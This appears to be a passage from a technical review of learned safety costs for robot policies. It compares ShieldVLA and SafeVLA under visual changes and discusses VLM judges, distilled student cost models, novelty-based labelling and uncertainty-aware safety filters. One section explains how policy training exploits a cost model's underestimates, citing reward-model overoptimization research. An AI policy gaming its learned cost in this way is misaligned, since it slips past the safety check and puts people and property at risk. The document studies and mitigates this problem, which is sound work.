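| Household fetching, ShieldVLA | 0.49 / 5.50 | 0.45 / 6.20 | 0.45 / 6.33 | 0.45 / 7.18 |

ShieldVLA had a lower cost than SafeVLA in every comparison. New colours raised SafeVLA's cost on TurtleBot-Nav by 55% and ShieldVLA's by 13%. In household navigation, ShieldVLA's cost fell under every change. A robot has no obvious reason to become safer in odd lighting, so a few high-cost episodes in the original test may explain the drop.

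The combined condition is harder to interpret because the main text describes it as new colours and new lighting applied together, while the appendix describes it as an average over the separate variants. ShieldVLA's combined costs can't be averages, since on all three tasks they lie outside the range of the two separate conditions. On TurtleBot-Nav, the average would be about 7.0 instead of the reported 10.7. However, the appendix gives a success rate of 0.54 for this condition, which matches the average, while the main table gives 0.51. The costs probably come from applying both changes together. If so, the hardest TurtleBot-Nav test raised both methods' costs by 55%, and ShieldVLA's cost remained lower only because it started lower.

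These tests measure the policy and provide little evidence about the critic. The trained policy runs without the gate or the critic, so the critic's value for a purple cylinder couldn't have steered the robot. This conflicts with Tayal and Nambi's suggestion that the critic's values fall when the scene looks unfamiliar, making the gate intervene earlier and steer the policy into recovery. They also don't report any critic values for recoloured frames, and a neural network's output can rise on an unfamiliar image as easily as it can fall.

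The missing test would take little effort. An engineer could render the same robot positions in the old and new colours, run the critic on both sets of images, and use the simulator's obstacle distances to count its misses and false alarms.

The judge's accuracy probably doesn't explain the robustness to colour either. The 2B judge's labels were no better than chance on difficult frames, yet the cost of the policy trained on them rose only 12% in the new colours, from 7.59 to 8.52. The relative rise was about the same with the 8B judge. The 8B judge's policy had the lower cost in every condition, with the widest gap under new lighting (5.70 against 7.60).

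None of these tests moved the camera, although changing the viewpoint was enough to remove the warning signal from the CLIP scores described earlier.

### How a policy finds the student's misses

New paint on an obstacle is unrelated to the student's mistakes. A change in the policy can be related to them, because training selects behaviour partly for its low predicted cost and so can favour behaviour whose cost the student underestimates.

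Suppose a robot has 1,000 equally rewarding ways to reach a mug, each with a true cost of 10, and the student's prediction errors follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. If the robot picks a way at random, the expected prediction is 10. If training picks the way with the lowest prediction, that prediction will be about 0.3, because the lowest of 1,000 such errors is typically about −9.7, but the true cost will still be 10. With only ten ways to choose from, the lowest prediction would be about 5.4, so searching more options produces a larger error from the same student. A test on held-out recordings would miss this effect because nobody chose those recordings for their low predicted costs.

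Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the equivalent effect for language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). A large reward model took the place of human judgment and labelled the training data for smaller ones, much as a judge labels frames for a student. They then trained language models to score well on the small reward models. The small model's score kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the large model's score with

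d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and α and β are fitted constants. The curve peaks at log d = α/β − 1, and training beyond that point makes the policy worse by the standard that the labels came from. Later work tried averaging or otherwise combining several reward models. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that this reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it, because the models shared some of their errors.

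A safety budget may weaken the effect, because the policy benefits little from lowering the predicted cost further once it is under budget. However, the policy still benefits from collecting reward wherever the model underestimates the cost. ShieldVLA's recovery update pushes the policy more directly to lower the predicted cost.

A direct test for learned costs would be to freeze the cost model, keep training the policy, and track the predicted and true costs together. An experiment described below, which switched robots, came close to this test and showed no sign of the problem, though under easy conditions.

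### Rescoring fresh rollouts

The simplest remedy is to keep collecting new labels from the judge. Wu and colleagues do this for their student, a small reward model that scores robot videos. After every K updates of the video model, the judge scores a fresh set of that model's videos, and the student trains on the new scores before the next round. They call this online iterative distillation and compare it with distilling once at the start.

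| | Distilled once | Refreshed during training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's total score (out of 10) | 8.09 ± 0.23 | 8.52 ± 0.15 |
| Judge's score for manipulation success (out of 2) | 1.58 ± 0.09 | 1.72 ± 0.07 |
| Perceptual image error (lower is better) | 0.176 ± 0.014 | 0.173 ± 0.013 |

The best competing system scored 7.74, so refreshing the student accounts for slightly more than half of the lead over it. But the judge that relabels the videos also grades the result. The higher total shows that refreshing keeps the video model closer to the judge's preferences, which would happen even if some of those preferences were wrong. The image error, which doesn't depend on the judge, barely changed. The paper's blinded human study checks the ranking of different systems, not the effect of refreshing.

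Refreshing can take little time. At 2.8 seconds per video, rescoring one batch of 16 videos every 20 steps would take about 37 minutes over 1,000 steps, compared with 12.5 hours for judging every video. The 20-step interval is only an example, and if the policy changes quickly, it may be long enough for the policy to find and exploit a new case that the student misses.

Rescoring should correct missed hazards better than false alarms. If the student gives a low cost to swinging the forearm over a glass, the policy will do it more often, the judge will label those frames, and training on its labels will raise the cost. If the student wrongly flags the area around the kettle, the policy will avoid it, so the judge will get no new frames from there and the error will remain. Occasional random exploration, or a few episodes from the original policy, would supply those frames. Rescoring can't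 help where the judge also misses the hazard.

### Labelling only what is new

Most new rollouts resemble old ones, so judging every one wastes queries. RLSF, mentioned earlier for its use of trajectory labels, collects labels only when the robot does something new (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024, *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*).

After each round of driving or walking, the program multiplies every visited state by a fixed random matrix and keeps only the signs of the results. This gives each state a short binary code, and states that point in similar directions tend to share one. The program counts how often each code has appeared in the labelled data. A state is novel if its count is zero, and a trajectory goes to the evaluator if it contains at least *e* novel states. (The printed algorithm has this test reversed, with a count above zero, so anyone reimplementing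 it should follow the text.)

The evaluator labels a trajectory segment unsafe if any state in it is unsafe. Every state in the segment gets the segment's label, and a small network trains on all the labels collected so far. The policy then trains on the network's costs, and the cycle repeats. The number of queries falls as the policy stabilizes, so nobody has to set a schedule for them.

Chirra and colleagues compared ways of choosing trajectories over three training runs. Choosing by novelty worked better than choosing the trajectories on which the network was least certain, which in turn worked better than choosing at random. The novelty rule used about 1,950 queries, while the alternatives were given 2,000 each.

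They also trained policies on 11 simulated control tasks and evaluated them with the true cost. On seven tasks, the policies came within about 80% of the best run of a standard method that knew the true cost. In a navigation task with a cost limit of 40, the average true cost was 35.1 for a simple "point" robot and 41.3 for a car. The best car run that used the true cost also exceeded the limit, at 41.7.

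The evaluator was a script that used the true cost, so its labels contained no errors. On the tasks with small obstacles, it labelled every state separately, because the robot touched those obstacles too briefly for longer segments to be useful. A wine glass would probably also need a separate label for each state.

Longer segments make the learned cost too high. With unlimited data, the network's probability that a state is safe becomes

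p = (count in safe segments) / (count in safe segments + count in unsafe segments)

An unsafe state never appears in a safe segment, so p, the fraction of its segments that are safe, is always 0. A safe state that appears in 30 safe segments and 70 unsafe ones gets p = 0.3, and the network wrongly assigns it a cost. All the errors are therefore false alarms, and a policy that meets the budget on the learned cost also meets it on the true cost. But this guarantee assumes that every state appears in the labelled data, and a new scene can contain states that don't. It also assumes a correct evaluator, since a VLM that labels an unsafe segment safe would introduce misses.

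Applying the novelty test to camera images would take more work. Chirra and colleagues used numerical readings such as speed and obstacle distance, which change when the danger changes. With image features, the result depends heavily on code length. Two feature vectors at an angle θ share an n-bit code with probability (1 − θ/π)ⁿ. If two images have a cosine similarity of 0.995, as images of a forearm 2 and 20 centimetres from a glass might, they share a 16-bit code about 60% of the time and a 64-bit code about 13% of the time. With a short code, the test would often classify the dangerous frame as familiar. Lengthening the code would make it also classify shadows and moved cushions as new, which would increase the number of queries.

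### Treating the unfamiliar as unsafe

Labels arrive only after the robot has visited a state, which is too late if the visit breaks something. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) instead make the robot avoid states that its training data don't cover. They extend the Hamilton-Jacobi filter of Nakamura and colleagues, which predicts the results of actions with a world model and overrides actions that would lead to failure. Their failure labels don't come from a VLM judge.

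One of their examples shows why the original filter needed this. They trained a world model on images of a simulated car, but the data didn't show the car entering one of the two forbidden regions. When the model simulated the car driving into that region, the car jumped to a safe place in the next predicted image. A critic trained on such sequences would learn that the region is harmless.

To detect these cases, Seo and colleagues train several networks to predict the next state from the present state and action. The networks start from different random weights. On transitions like those in the training data they give similar predictions, and elsewhere they tend to diverge. The uncertainty u is

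u = entropy of the combined prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions

Subtracting the second term removes ordinary randomness from u. If a block can fall either way and every network predicts the same wide spread of outcomes, the two terms are equal and u is zero. If each network predicts a different outcome with a narrow spread, u is large.

Conformal prediction sets the alarm threshold ε, using held-out data to limit the rate of false alarms. For each held-out trajectory, it finds the level of u that only a small, chosen share of steps exceed, then sorts these levels across trajectories. With 99 trajectories and a 5% error rate, ε is the 95th smallest level. A new trajectory from the same source then has at least a 95% chance of having no more than the chosen share of its steps flagged. This limits false alarms in familiar conditions but doesn't guarantee how many unfamiliar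 transitions the threshold will catch.

The last step changes the safety margin from ℓ to

min(ℓ, κ(ε − u))

where κ is a positive scaling constant. If ℓ = 0.6, ε = 1, u = 1.4 and κ = 1, the new margin is −0.4, so the critic treats a state that looks safe as a failure. Because the critic tracks the worst margin to come, it also learns to avoid actions that lead towards unfamiliar states.

In one test with a simulated car, the training data contained no failures, so the filter could recognise the forbidden areas only because they were unfamiliar. The table shows how its errors changed when Seo and colleagues moved the threshold.

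| Threshold | Safe states scored unsafe | Unsafe states scored safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 lower | 15% | 4% |
| Calibrated | 7% | 5% |
| 0.3 higher | 2% | 57% |

Raising the threshold by 0.3 avoided a few false alarms but let through more than half of the unsafe states. Lowering it by 0.3 doubled the false alarms and caught almost no additional unsafe states.

The effect on useful work was visible in a harder task, where a simulated arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one, starting from 1,000 different positions.

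| Filter | Succeeded safely | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and u | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| Known failures and total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Adding u cut failures by a third compared with the filter for known failures, but it also led to five times as many overridden actions and more timeouts. The measure in the last row, which doesn't separate missing knowledge from ordinary randomness, had the lowest failure rate, contrary to the paper's text. However, the two-point difference could be due to chance, and more than a quarter of its attempts ended unfinished.

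Seo and colleagues used a real robot arm playing Jenga to replay 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower fell less often with the uncertainty-aware filter than with the earlier filter.

This approach is least suited to the changes of colour and lighting described above. Seo and colleagues assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no visual distractions appear. If someone repaints the kitchen, every available action may lead to another unfamiliar state, so the filter cannot steer the robot back to a familiar one. A harmless new tablecloth could stop the robot from working. The networks can also all make the same wrong prediction, particularly when they were trained on the same biased data.

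Avoiding everything unfamiliar also conflicts with the novelty rule, which requires the robot to visit new states so that an evaluator can label them. Without those visits, the robot won't collect the labels that would show which new things are harmless.

### Handing uncertain frames back to the judge

The judge can resolve this conflict if the robot or training program sends it unfamiliar frames before treating them as permanently unsafe. For a cost classifier, an engineer could train several small students on the same labels and use the entropy formula above to measure how much they disagree.

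If two students both give a frame 0.5, their disagreement is zero. If one gives 0.05 and the other 0.95, their average is still 0.5, but their disagreement is about 0.71 bits. The second frame is the better one to send to the judge, because the judge's labels for frames like the first were probably split, and another label would add little. Tayal and Nambi's judge ranked frames near the obstacle's boundary little better than chance, so it is a poor check on the students at borderline distances. It may do better on a new object or an unusual view.

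TurtleBot-Nav gives a realistic query budget. Training runs 12 million steps in about eight hours, or 1.5 million an hour. A second set of eight GPUs could judge about 59,000 frames an hour, or 3.9% of the steps. Suppose the students disagree on 30% of frames at first, and on fewer as new labels arrive. Suppose also that the program flags these frames but sends only one in ten to be judged, because consecutive frames look alike.

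| Period | Steps | Frames flagged | Queries if all flagged frames go to the judge | Queries at one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | 1.5 million | 30% | 450,000 | 45,000 |
| Next three hours | 4.5 million | 5% | 225,000 | 22,500 |
| Last four hours | 6 million | 1% | 60,000 | 6,000 |
| Total | 12 million | 6.1% | 735,000 | 73,500 |

Sending every flagged frame to the judge would exceed its capacity more than sevenfold in the first hour. Sending one in ten flagged frames leaves capacity for another 10,000 randomly chosen frames an hour. This plan needs 153,500 queries, or about 2.6 hours of judging, whereas judging every frame would take about 203 hours.

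The random frames are needed because the uncertainty rule selects frames where the students disagree, so it would never select one where they all make the same mistake. They are also needed to calibrate the cost, because frames selected for disagreement are unrepresentative and would distort the budget if used alone.

The program must still assign a cost to flagged frames before their labels arrive. It could use the highest of the students' scores until the judge's label replaces it, which would make the policy temporarily cautious. Copying one label to all ten frames would be risky, because the robot can travel a metre over those frames.

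On a physical robot, the main drawback of querying the judge is the delay. If the judge takes two seconds and the robot pauses for each answer, it stands still about 9% of the time with one query per 20 seconds of movement, and half the time with one query per two seconds of movement. While waiting, a robot on open floor may only need to slow down, but an arm beside a glass should stop. A wrong answer also matters more during operation than in training, where other labels can outweigh it. The best VLM in the failure-detection test described earlier missed 44% of failures, so the arm shouldn't resume moving on the VLM's approval alone.

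### A different robot or hazard

A cost model would be more useful if engineers could reuse it on another robot without collecting new labels. Chirra and colleagues tried this by learning a cost with the point robot, freezing it, and using it to train a four-legged robot called Doggo from scratch. The cost model received only readings about the surroundings, such as the distance to obstacles, not about the robot's own body. The table compares the result with training on the true cost, averaged over three runs.

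| Task | Measure | True cost | Transferred cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle (stay within a boundary) | Reward | 2.69 ± 0.24 | 2.00 ± 0.27 |
| | Steps in violation | 0.63% | 0.18% |
| Goal (reach a target among obstacles) | Reward | 1.45 ± 0.06 | 1.20 ± 0.26 |
| | True cost (limit 40) | 40.9 ± 4.8 | 37.3 ± 6.8 |

The transferred cost was at least as safe on both tasks but earned 26% less reward on Circle and 17% less on Goal. On Circle, the labels covered whole episodes. Such labels tend to produce false alarms, which is consistent with the lower reward. On Goal, where each state had its own label, the difference in reward is about as large as the variation between runs.

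This experiment also provides evidence about over-optimisation. Doggo's policy trained from start to finish against a cost model that received no new labels, so it could have exploited the model's misses. The policy's true cost still stayed below the limit on average. However, the conditions were favourable, because the original labels were exact and the inputs were a few meaningful numbers, so there were probably few misses to exploit.

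A student that uses camera images would be harder to transfer to a new robot than one that uses distance readings. An obstacle one metre away gives a similar distance reading on both robots, but a camera mounted at a different height produces a different image, and a new arm may block part of it. Even when the distance reading is correct, the cost may need to change, because a gap that is safe for a small robot may be too narrow for a large one.

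ShieldVLA's results on several robots don't measure this kind of transfer, because Tayal and Nambi trained a separate critic for each task and used different rubrics for the navigation, household and tabletop robots. They also expect that the judge's scores will need recalibrating for a physical robot.

The judge and the student differ most clearly on new hazards. If a household starts using candles, an engineer can add a rubric about open flames in a few minutes, and the judge can apply it to the next frame. The student needs labelled frames of candles, and relabelling old recordings won't help if none of them show a lit candle. Until the engineer collects new frames, the student may give a flame the same low score as any other small object on the table.
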